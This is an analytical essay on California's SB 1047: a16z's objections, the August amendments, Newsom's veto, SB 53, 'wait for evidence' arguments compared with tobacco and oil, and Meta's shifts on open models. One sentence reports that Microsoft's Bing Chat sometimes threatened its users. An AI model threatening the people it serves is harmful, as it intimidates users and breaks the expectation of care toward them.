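Opponents made the perjury claim in several versions, some more accurate than others. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in an earlier interview with its partner Anjney Midha that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new office. This was roughly correct if the misrepresentation was deliberate. Y Combinator's claim about failing to anticipate misuse was wrong. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds, listed "criminal liability" among the penalties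 without explaining what a person would have to do to incur it. The NVCA (2024) also wrote that the bill was aimed at "any kind of foreseeable harm", although the bill was limited to catastrophes.

Ramaswamy accepted that perjury requires knowledge, but argued that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". Brookings explained that a Californian court can convict someone of perjury only if they willfully stated as true something they knew was false. An officer who failed to think of a danger would not meet that test. The bill also covered only harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", which excludes far-fetched ones.

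He also complained that software developers had never had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before releasing it. SB 1047 did not require this, since developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the first certification.

The letter's better argument was that officers would have to swear to a very uncertain assessment of the risk that their own precautions would fail, which nobody knew how to measure well. Honest officers would probably have been safe from conviction, but they might still have feared an investigation, and their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger. Brookings mentioned a related worry about ambitious prosecutors, but noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. Wiener had called it misleading to speak of criminal liability for model developers. That was a little unfair, since the legislature's lawyers wrote in their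 summary that the bill expanded the scope of the crime of perjury.

### Where a16z read the bill more accurately than its author

The firm was right about the shutdown rule. Wiener had written that it clearly did not apply to models outside a developer's control. But the July text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer", and that last condition applied only to the derivatives. Brookings thought the wording was ambiguous, because an unmodified copy of a model also counted as a derivative. An open-weights developer could reasonably have worried that the rule might require it to shut down copies on other people's computers.

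Ramaswamy also exaggerated this point. He claimed that developers would have to build a "kill switch" into every model because they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. In practice, a company knows when it is about to spend $100 million on computing, and the bill based that cost on prices at the start of training.

Wiener also described his bill's liability as narrower than it was. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The July text required harm or imminent risk before a court could order a shutdown, but set no such condition on financial penalties. From 2026 the state could have fined a developer for a poor safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong.

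Wiener said the bill applied to companies doing business in California, but as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the text had no clause about doing business in the state. Ramaswamy concluded from this both that the bill unlawfully reached into other states and that developers could avoid it by moving to one, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

### The burden on open models

The firm had a direct interest in how the bill treated open models. In a podcast episode a year later, *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed why open-source AI is a "business strategy" and not only an ideology. Ramaswamy wrote in 2024 that SB 1047 favoured closed models, but most of his argument was about an advisory committee that the bill required to write guidelines for open-source models. He feared that the attorney general might sue developers who ignored the guidelines.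 This was unlikely, because the guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harms. He was right that the bill gave open developers little legal protection, though he did not mention that it reserved a seat for them on the new office's five-member board.

A stronger argument against the bill is that one of its rules would have been much harder for open developers to obey than for closed ones, even though the text treated them the same. The rule required the original developer to take reasonable measures to stop derivatives of its model from causing critical harms. An open developer cannot monitor or block users after release, and Brookings noted that determined users could remove the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

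This disadvantage may be justified, because if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to recall it is a good reason for more caution before release. People who thought such models were far off could reasonably see the rule as only a burden on open development, while those who expected them soon could see it as the purpose of the bill. Ramaswamy did not discuss when such models might arrive.

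### "Essentially nil"

The letter's most dismissive phrase, "essentially nil", describes the bill's benefits as part of a constitutional argument. American courts can strike down a state law if it burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state, so Ramaswamy had a legal reason to call the benefits negligible and the burdens "tremendous". He argued that another law would add little because existing laws already ban weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, not that AI was harmless.

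Those laws punish the attacker. They do not require an AI company to find out whether its model would help the attacker, and someone who is planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by a further charge. The expected yearly benefit of a safety rule is roughly

benefit = p × r × D

where p is the chance that a covered model would otherwise cause a critical harm that year, r is the share of that chance which the rule removes, and D is the damage. By the bill's own definition D was very large. The benefit could be close to zero only if p or r was.

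If p is 1%, r is 10% and D is $10 billion, all invented numbers, the benefit is $10 million a year. Someone could accept these figures and still oppose the bill, since the costs to the industry might well be higher. But that argument about costs requires an estimate of the risk, which Ramaswamy did not give.

He could have found better support in Wiener's own letter. If the large laboratories were already going to test their models, a law requiring tests would change little, and r would be small. Anthropic (2024) answered this point in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some companies still had no safety policy, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He expected serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Anthropic already had a safety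 policy, so a law requiring one would have cost it less than it cost rivals without one.

### The August amendments

On 15 August a committee of the state Assembly approved many changes to the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, lists them from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill. The table compares the text Ramaswamy criticised with the text the Legislature passed at the end of the month.

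| Subject | Text on 2 August | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, no minimum cost | Same computing threshold, and a cost above $10 million |
| Shutdown | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
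| Fines on developers | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk |
| Public-records requests | No exemption for safety documents | Explicit exemption |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the state | Redacted copy for the public as well |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |

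Four of these changes addressed complaints in a16z's letter that had some basis in the bill's text: perjury, the cost of fine-tuning, shutdown and confidential documents. Other opponents had raised some of the same points, so the changes can't be attributed to a16z alone. Anthropic requested the change to fines, which Brookings considered the most significant because it greatly weakened the bill's power to prevent harm. Two changes made the bill stricter by starting audits earlier and letting the public see the safety protocols.

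At least one amendment may have been a response to a false claim. Some opponents had said that developers would have to prove their models could never cause a catastrophe. In *Lies and deception*, an article highly critical of a16z, Lovely quoted the firm making the same claim. The bill had required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. By August, Ramaswamy was quoting that definition and complaining that it was too vague. Brookings thought the misrepresentation had probably contributed to the phrase's removal.

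If defects in the text had been the main reason for opposing the bill, the amendments should have changed some minds. Anthropic, which had earlier offered to support the bill only with amendments, now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The NVCA still asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, also kept its objections. Its statement listed burdens on open-source development and less access to advanced models for startups, which the amendments had only partly dealt with, so persistent opposition is not proof of bad faith.

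### Supporters, opponents and their stakes

The investors who campaigned hardest had mostly indirect stakes. About half of Y Combinator's startups worked on AI, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), but few would ever have trained a covered model. Many of them needed cheap access to other people's models, particularly open ones. An investor could also hope that one of its companies would grow into a frontier developer. These interests are real, but they do not mean that the bill itself placed duties on ordinary startups.

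The companies the bill would have regulated disagreed about it. Meta and Google wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable for AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, so it had more to fear from the bill's duties concerning derivative models. OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, the same day Anthropic gave cautious approval. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply.

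OpenAI did not dismiss the danger. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it supported the bill's focus on safe development, but that the federal government was better placed to handle risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was not quite fair, because OpenAI had objected to enforcement by state agencies. Federal experts do know more about weapons, but Congress had passed no comparable law and Amodei doubted that it would act in time, so a company that accepted only federal rules could expect to face no rules for a while.

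Some opponents had called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. A supporter writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten replied that three of those companies had publicly opposed it. Their opposition is good evidence that the industry's leaders did not expect the bill to benefit them. It does not rule out that the bill would have helped them against smaller rivals, since a company may dislike a rule that hurts its competitors even more. It is more plausible that Anthropic sought regulatory capture, but the company asked the legislature to weaken the enforcement it would have faced. Musk's support seems to go against his own commercial interest, although the bill would also have constrained OpenAI, with which he was in a bitter dispute.

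In an opinion piece that Fortune published on 6 August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt startups, universities and open-source developers. Fortune's note about the author did not mention World Labs, the company she had co-founded. According to the magazine's profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, World Labs raised $230 million in initial funding, led by a16z and two other firms. Readers should have been told, but the omission does not show that the money changed her mind. She had been asking for more public computing for universities since 2020, well before the company existed.

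Li was right that the July text required a shutdown capability for every model above the threshold, but wrong that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models, since few of them could afford the $100 million in training costs that brought a model under the bill. She admitted that no university model reached the threshold, and her warning of a "death knell" for academic AI depended mainly on whether companies would stop releasing open models. In an open letter titled *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that her account did not match his understanding of the bill and complained that she offered too little by way of an alternative.

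People without an evident stake also opposed the bill. A group of researchers at Caltech objected that it would be "virtually impossible" to guarantee a model's safety. That was true, but the bill did not require a guarantee. Investors made the same mistake, so financial interest cannot be the only explanation for it. The researchers may have misread a complicated text on their own, or picked up a claim that the campaign had already spread. Lovely, who accused a16z of lying, named the journalist Timothy Lee and the policy analyst Dean Ball as critics who had argued in good faith. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, several Democratic members of Congress acknowledged that the August changes had improved the bill but saw "substantial problems" in its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

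Academics were divided. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said that its signers held differing views about the risks but agreed that Newsom should sign the bill. The *Open Letter* asking him for a veto was signed by a doctoral student at Cornell and a much larger number of founders and company employees. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported the bill, according to Lovely. Many of them probably held shares in the companies it would have regulated, and most worked for an employer that had criticised it, so their support deserves more weight than their opposition would have.

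### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley noted that his concerns were about which models the bill covered. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and he said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. This was nearly the reverse of a16z's complaint that the bill reached too many companies. The campaign may still have influenced him by making the bill politically riskier to sign, but he did not adopt the claim that it had almost no benefits.

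Casado acknowledged that he had an interest in the campaign. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said at a conference that December. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) reported that he wanted academics and technologists to inform policymakers in future. Casado still thought SB 1047 was the worst of the AI bills before American lawmakers, because it made developers liable. He conceded that liability might be "something worth doing with AI, maybe", but called it a break with decades of software policy. This argument is more careful than the one in the firm's letter, and it does not depend on the risk being small.

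Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, or make developers liable for what their models do. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they cooperated with federal testers or signed the European Union's code of practice.

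SB 53 met a16z's request for thresholds based on revenue. But like New York's RAISE Act, it singles out a handful of companies, the kind of law Perault had said the firm feared most. In 2026 a group that a16z backs lobbied for federal transparency rules. The lobbying fits Ramaswamy's argument that a single state should not regulate a national industry. It could also serve the firm's interests, since Congress can override state laws, and replacing SB 53 with a light federal rule would leave developers with fewer duties.

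## Calls to wait for more evidence, and the comparison with tobacco and oil

Many opponents of SB 1047 said that nobody had yet shown the dangers it addressed to be real, and that lawmakers should wait until somebody did. Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill. Critics reply that tobacco and oil companies also kept asking for more evidence long after their own scientists had found it.

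### Two meanings of marginal risk

Casado (2024), a venture investor, made his version of this argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, published in December 2024. He pointed out that governments have spent decades developing rules for computer systems, and that those rules already apply to every AI system. Sometimes a technology creates a danger that existing rules cannot handle, as the early internet did with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. He therefore argued that lawmakers should find out what AI adds to the dangers of existing computers before they write new rules. In his view, rules written without that knowledge usually fail and can weaken security, as he thinks backdoors in encryption might.

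Fortune was the first to publish Casado's essay and identified him as an a16z partner in the headline, so readers could see his stake. The firm later proposed marginal risk as a test for federal legislation. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says any new laws should rest on evidence and clearly define the marginal risks they address.

Marginal risk is usually a quantity:

marginal risk = (P₁ − P₀) × D

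where P₁ is the chance of some harm when criminals or careless users have AI, P₀ is the chance when they have only older tools, and D is the damage. Casado defined it differently, as "a new class of risk" that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". Suppose that AI triples the number of pensioners who lose their savings to telephone fraud. By the formula, AI has added a great deal of risk. By Casado's definition it may have added none, because fraud is an old crime and already illegal. His test is much harder for a proposed law to pass.

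Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. If each new model makes a certain crime 10% more likely than the previous model did, a developer who compares every release with the one before will always report a small marginal risk. After ten releases, the crime is about 2.6 times as likely as it was before the first.

Casado gave two examples of fears that had not come true. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about misuse. Companies now run far more powerful models with what he called minimal effects on security. People had also warned that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, and he had not seen "a single meaningful example". These are fair criticisms of those predictions, but they are weak evidence about more capable models. He also wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving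 cars and medical diagnosis, but a car's safety record doesn't show whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus.

He said the discussion of marginal risk was still based on "research questions and hypotheticals". That was roughly fair in 2024, but it became less so for biological weapons, because by mid-2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of the risk from their newest models.

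### What the academics asked for

Casado wrote that "a highly respected collection of organized experts" had said the same. He almost certainly meant Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), seventeen researchers who published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* five days before the veto. One of them, Dawn Song of Berkeley, had appeared on stage with him a few days before his essay came out (Fortune, 2024).

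Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wrote that a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good, and they saw no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and Biden's executive order. They wanted researchers to study a wide range of risks, from discrimination to extreme ones, and to compare each with what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

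However, they did not advise governments to do nothing. They wrote that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks, and they suggested a registry of capable models. They expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible. They also proposed a blueprint in which people who disagree about the future would agree in advance which policy should follow each discovery. Casado mentioned none of these proposals.

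### When waiting pays

Waiting makes sense when better information is on its way and a bad law would be hard to repeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do $100 billion of damage, and a law costing $5 billion would prevent all of it. Compared with never regulating, the expected gains in billions of dollars are

act now: 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5

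wait for evidence: 0.10 × t × (100 − 5) = 9.5t

where t is the chance that, if the danger is real, convincing evidence arrives before the damage does. If it always arrives in time, waiting is worth $9.5 billion, nearly twice as much as acting now, because the country pays for the law only if it needs it. Waiting remains the better choice as long as t is above about 53%.

Evidence of faked election videos is probably easy to gather, since they circulate in public and researchers can count them. For an engineered disease, the first convincing evidence might be the outbreak. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes don't rule out a high risk of failure. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still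 complete nine in a row about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that the available evidence depends partly on the law. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched it but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff might later obtain the documents. Legislatures may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies have good reasons not to produce.

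Casper and colleagues separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union. They counted only one in the United States, the creation of a government institute for AI safety. California's SB 53 has since added versions of three more by requiring published safety plans and incident reports and by protecting whistleblowers.

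In the invented example, if evidence has a 50% chance of arriving in time, waiting is worth $4.75 billion, slightly less than acting now. A reporting rule that cost $200 million and raised that chance to 80% would increase the value of waiting to $7.4 billion, more than acting now or waiting without the rule.

Casper and colleagues take the costs of a registration rule a little too lightly. They call the extra paperwork practically negligible, which may be true for Google, but Perault worried that any law written for a handful of companies helps keep their number small. They deal better with the objection that disclosure leads to stricter laws later. They reply that if it did, it would be because the information had persuaded people, which anyone who has asked for evidence-based policy can hardly object to.

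Many bills mix the two kinds of rule. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Someone who thought the evidence was too weak to justify the ban could still have supported the audits.

Casper and colleagues are closer to Bommasani and colleagues than to Casado on process rules. They mainly criticized the seventeen researchers' proposals as vague. For example, one of the milestones was a taxonomy of AI risks, and a large one already existed.

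### Five authors with company ties

They also complained about disclosure. The article listed only a university for each author, but five of the seventeen also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl). In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies, and that the article reflected only their personal views.

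Casper and colleagues overstated the evidence when they called these ties "conveniently hidden". The five held their positions openly, and anyone who searched for Pineau's name would have found the tie to Meta. But disclosure is meant to spare readers that search, and a legislator's assistant is unlikely to look up seventeen professors.

The same seventeen researchers and three others published a revised version in July 2025 that addressed much of the criticism. This time they listed many of their commercial ties, including those of Li, Liang, Stoica and several authors whom Casper and colleagues had not named. They also warned that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation, and recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

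The ties probably did not shape the original article much. Twelve of its authors were not on the critics' list, and the transparency requirements it favoured would have applied to Meta, among others. The ties matter more for how Casado used the article. He presented the researchers as independent support for his view, but a16z had helped lead the first funding of World Labs and was an early investor in Databricks and Anyscale.

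### What tobacco money bought

Historians know a lot about the tobacco companies' intentions because lawsuits in the 1990s made their internal files public. In 1954, after medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to work closely with public-health experts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that they had accepted the studies' conclusions internally. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of the research, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else,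 such as keeping pet birds.

Reviews of research on passive smoking show a measurable link between industry money and conclusions. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors (13%). After accounting for these ties, they found that neither a review's quality nor its peer-review status predicted its conclusion.

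BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm, but it misread an odds ratio that had been adjusted for other differences between the reviews. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews. That makes the finding about seven times as likely among authors with ties, which is still a very large difference. It does not show that the companies changed anyone's mind, because they looked for scientists who already agreed with them, and selection alone could produce a large gap. About three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

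The industry's reviewers were wrong. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, summarised 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raised the risk of eleven diseases or health problems, with no significant link to eight others. Sceptics were right that the risk to each person was small. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, estimated that passive smoking added about as much lung cancer risk as smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. Law was reviewing a book by P. N. Lee, who argued that there was no hazard and did not tell readers that he was a consultant for the tobacco industry. Law objected to the omission but based his disagreement on the findings of expert committees in various countries, which had already examined the evidence and found a definite hazard.

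### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Oil is a closer parallel to AI than tobacco is, because climate damage was still a forecast when oil companies began to study it. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected 16 temperature projections that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. They compared the projections with the temperatures that followed.

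A good climate model can give a bad forecast if its users guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Supran and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly each model responded to a given amount of extra heating:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the extra heating from human activity, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is roughly the warming the model implies for a doubling.

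"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections", published in Science in 2023, found that 63% to 83% of the projections by the company's scientists were accurate. Their average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government models. They also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In public, ExxonMobil exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and claimed not to know whether human-caused warming was detectable.

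ExxonMobil says its critics have accused it falsely. Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a statement from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where Rahmstorf works. Supran and Oreskes have disclosed that they gave expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. Their test of accuracy also somewhat favoured vague forecasts, since a projection passed if its margin of error covered the difference between the projection and what happened. But the models did well on a separate measure that gives closer projections higher scores, and the contrast with the company's public statements does not depend on the exact percentage.

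### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla identified four reasons tobacco companies funded universities: to look responsible, to influence what universities did, to steer researchers' questions, and to find friendly academics who could speak for them. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that money from large technology companies can have the same effects even if nobody intends it.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those whose funding was known, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company, and 84% had some financial link to one when student fellowships and past jobs were included. For professors who had published on AI ethics, the figures were 58% and 97%.

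Direct funding was as common among AI professors in general as among those who worked on ethics. By the same count, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind had received it, which is also 58%, so the ethics figure is not good evidence that companies were courting ethicists. The true share for ethics could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, because Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 16 of the 49 professors in that group. More importantly, they did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, a comparison Barnes and Bero had made for passive smoking. This would have been difficult, since Abdalla and Abdalla found only one ethics professor without any link.

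They had more direct evidence from Google, which told its own scientists in leaked documents to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google also seems to accept that a funder's interests can be a reason to question someone's work. It once questioned the work of a group that criticised it because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded the group.

### Baum's forecast

In *October Newsletter* (2018), Baum announced a paper on the use of scepticism about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as a political tool. He runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies dangers such as superintelligence, so he is a party to the debate. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as preventing regulation.

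At the time he found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Nobody was buying advertisements to promote it, and only 2 of 45 projects working on human-level general AI dismissed the risk. But he thought a campaign like the tobacco industry's could work even better for AI. The experts who understand the technology best are often the people building it, as though tobacco growers had been in charge of studying cancer. Many academics were already sceptical because earlier AI booms had collapsed, so companies would not need to pay for sceptics. No safe experiment can settle the question, and some of the companies run the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

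He added that the sceptics might be right, and that companies could instead avoid regulation by expressing concern about AI to look responsible. Later events somewhat resembled both scenarios. But the organised campaign against SB 1047 came mostly from investors, whereas he had been watching the large corporations that develop AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Casper and colleagues asked readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate and which came from the debates over tobacco and climate change. The quotations sound alike, but people who ask for more evidence sound much the same whether or not the evidence exists. The comparison therefore has to be about what each group knew at the time.

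The tobacco companies had studies linking smoking to a disease that was already killing their customers. Exxon had only forecasts at first, but its own scientists and independent scientists agreed on them, and the physics of greenhouse gases was simple enough to test in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems will behave as they become more capable. Independent experts also give very different estimates of the largest risks, so an investor who doubts those estimates is not contradicting settled science.

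*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the language of the climate debate. It compares the AI industry to tobacco and oil companies and defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. Yampolskiy meant mainly the consensus of AI safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried, so it is not equivalent to the findings of medical committees whose members had no such prior commitment. He conceded that the evidence for risks from superintelligence is weaker than for risks from existing systems. In a later survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote that they could not in good faith say whether a sceptic had a hidden motive.

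The comparison is more useful for harms that people can already observe, such as AI-assisted scams, faked sexual images and discrimination. A company that denied those harms despite evidence of them in its own records would be acting much as the tobacco companies did.

No internal documents have emerged in which a16z or its allies privately accepted a risk that they denied in public. That is only weak evidence in their favour, since the tobacco companies' files stayed secret for more than forty years. However, investors may have nothing comparable to hide, because they don't run the laboratories that test frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI do, and they have published some findings that make their products look more dangerous, whereas Exxon publicly played down risks that its own research had identified.

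### Scholars without an investor's stake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton share some of Casado's doubts. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, they called it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the prediction. They also argued that governments should not base policy on speculative estimates. Narayanan co-wrote the 2024 article with sixteen others, but he was not among the five whose company ties the critics listed. He and Kapoor have a book and a reputation to protect, but the book attacks exaggerated claims about what AI can do, which does little to help people who invest in it.

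Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from missing data is not conclusive. In 1982 Exxon's scientists had no data on what industrial emissions would do over the next forty years, but they forecast the warming well because they had a good theory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI has no such theory, which is true for now. But if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can call it negligible either. Their view supports Casado's complaint about hypotheticals but undermines his claim that AI is tremendously safe.

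Narayanan also draws different practical conclusions. He co-wrote the July 2025 revision of the researchers' article, which recommended that governments strengthen society's defences against threats that are already serious without AI. For biological weapons, that could mean looking at the companies that sell biological materials as well as at AI developers. Another such defence is better computer security, which would help against human criminals even if the worst forecasts about AI were wrong. Casado, who also thinks the forecasts are weak, suggested that the best policy might be "to invest aggressively in AI rather than to encumber it".

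## Meta and Mistral: whether views moved when business positions moved

If an opinion about AI risk depends on a financial interest, it should change when the interest does. This is hard to check for venture investors, whose interest in light regulation changes little from year to year. It is easier to check for Meta, which gave away its best AI models in 2024, kept its best model closed in April 2026, and started giving some away again that August. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left during this period to start a company. In France, a former minister acquired shares in Mistral, an AI developer that was trying to soften the European Union's AI Act.

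AI improved a great deal over the same years, so people could also have changed their minds because of new evidence. To tell whether evidence or business interests explain a change, it helps to look at the order of events and at whether the reasons people gave for a decision still applied when they reversed it.

### Zuckerberg's reasons for giving Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, openly gave commercial reasons for releasing open weights in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta makes its money from advertising, and he wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so a free model would not reduce Meta's revenue as it would OpenAI's. He had spent years building apps under Apple's rules and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs,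 because suppliers then standardised on them, and he hoped for a similar benefit from Llama, Meta's AI model.

Doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to "blow open the field" with a free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). Llama's licence fits that reading, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition that affected its largest rivals and hardly anyone else.

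Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them for flaws and because, if everyone had similar models, governments could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. But on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that April, two years before Meta closed a model, he had already given two possible reasons for closing one. He said Meta would not open a model if its abilities made that irresponsible, and that opening a model would be a harder economic decision if the model itself became the product.

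### From Llama to Muse

Meta published its first framework for catastrophic risks in February 2025. The outcomes it wanted to prevent included helping people with little skill make known biological and chemical weapons. Meta was still committed to openness, and noted in a later version of the framework that it had been open-sourcing AI research and models for over a decade.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed many developers. Critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer. On 14 July The New York Times reported that members of Wang's new laboratory had discussed dropping Meta's largest open model and building a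 closed one instead. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed.

Sixteen days later Zuckerberg published another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought the change of tone might mean Meta was preparing to release fewer open models. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said his thinking had not particularly changed. He mentioned safety again, but added that some models had become too large for most people to run and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

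Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, on 8 April 2026 without open weights. It hoped to open later versions, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Wang told Bloomberg that Meta had kept the model closed after elevated risks, including biological ones, were flagged during early training, according to Particle.news' summary of the interview, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*.

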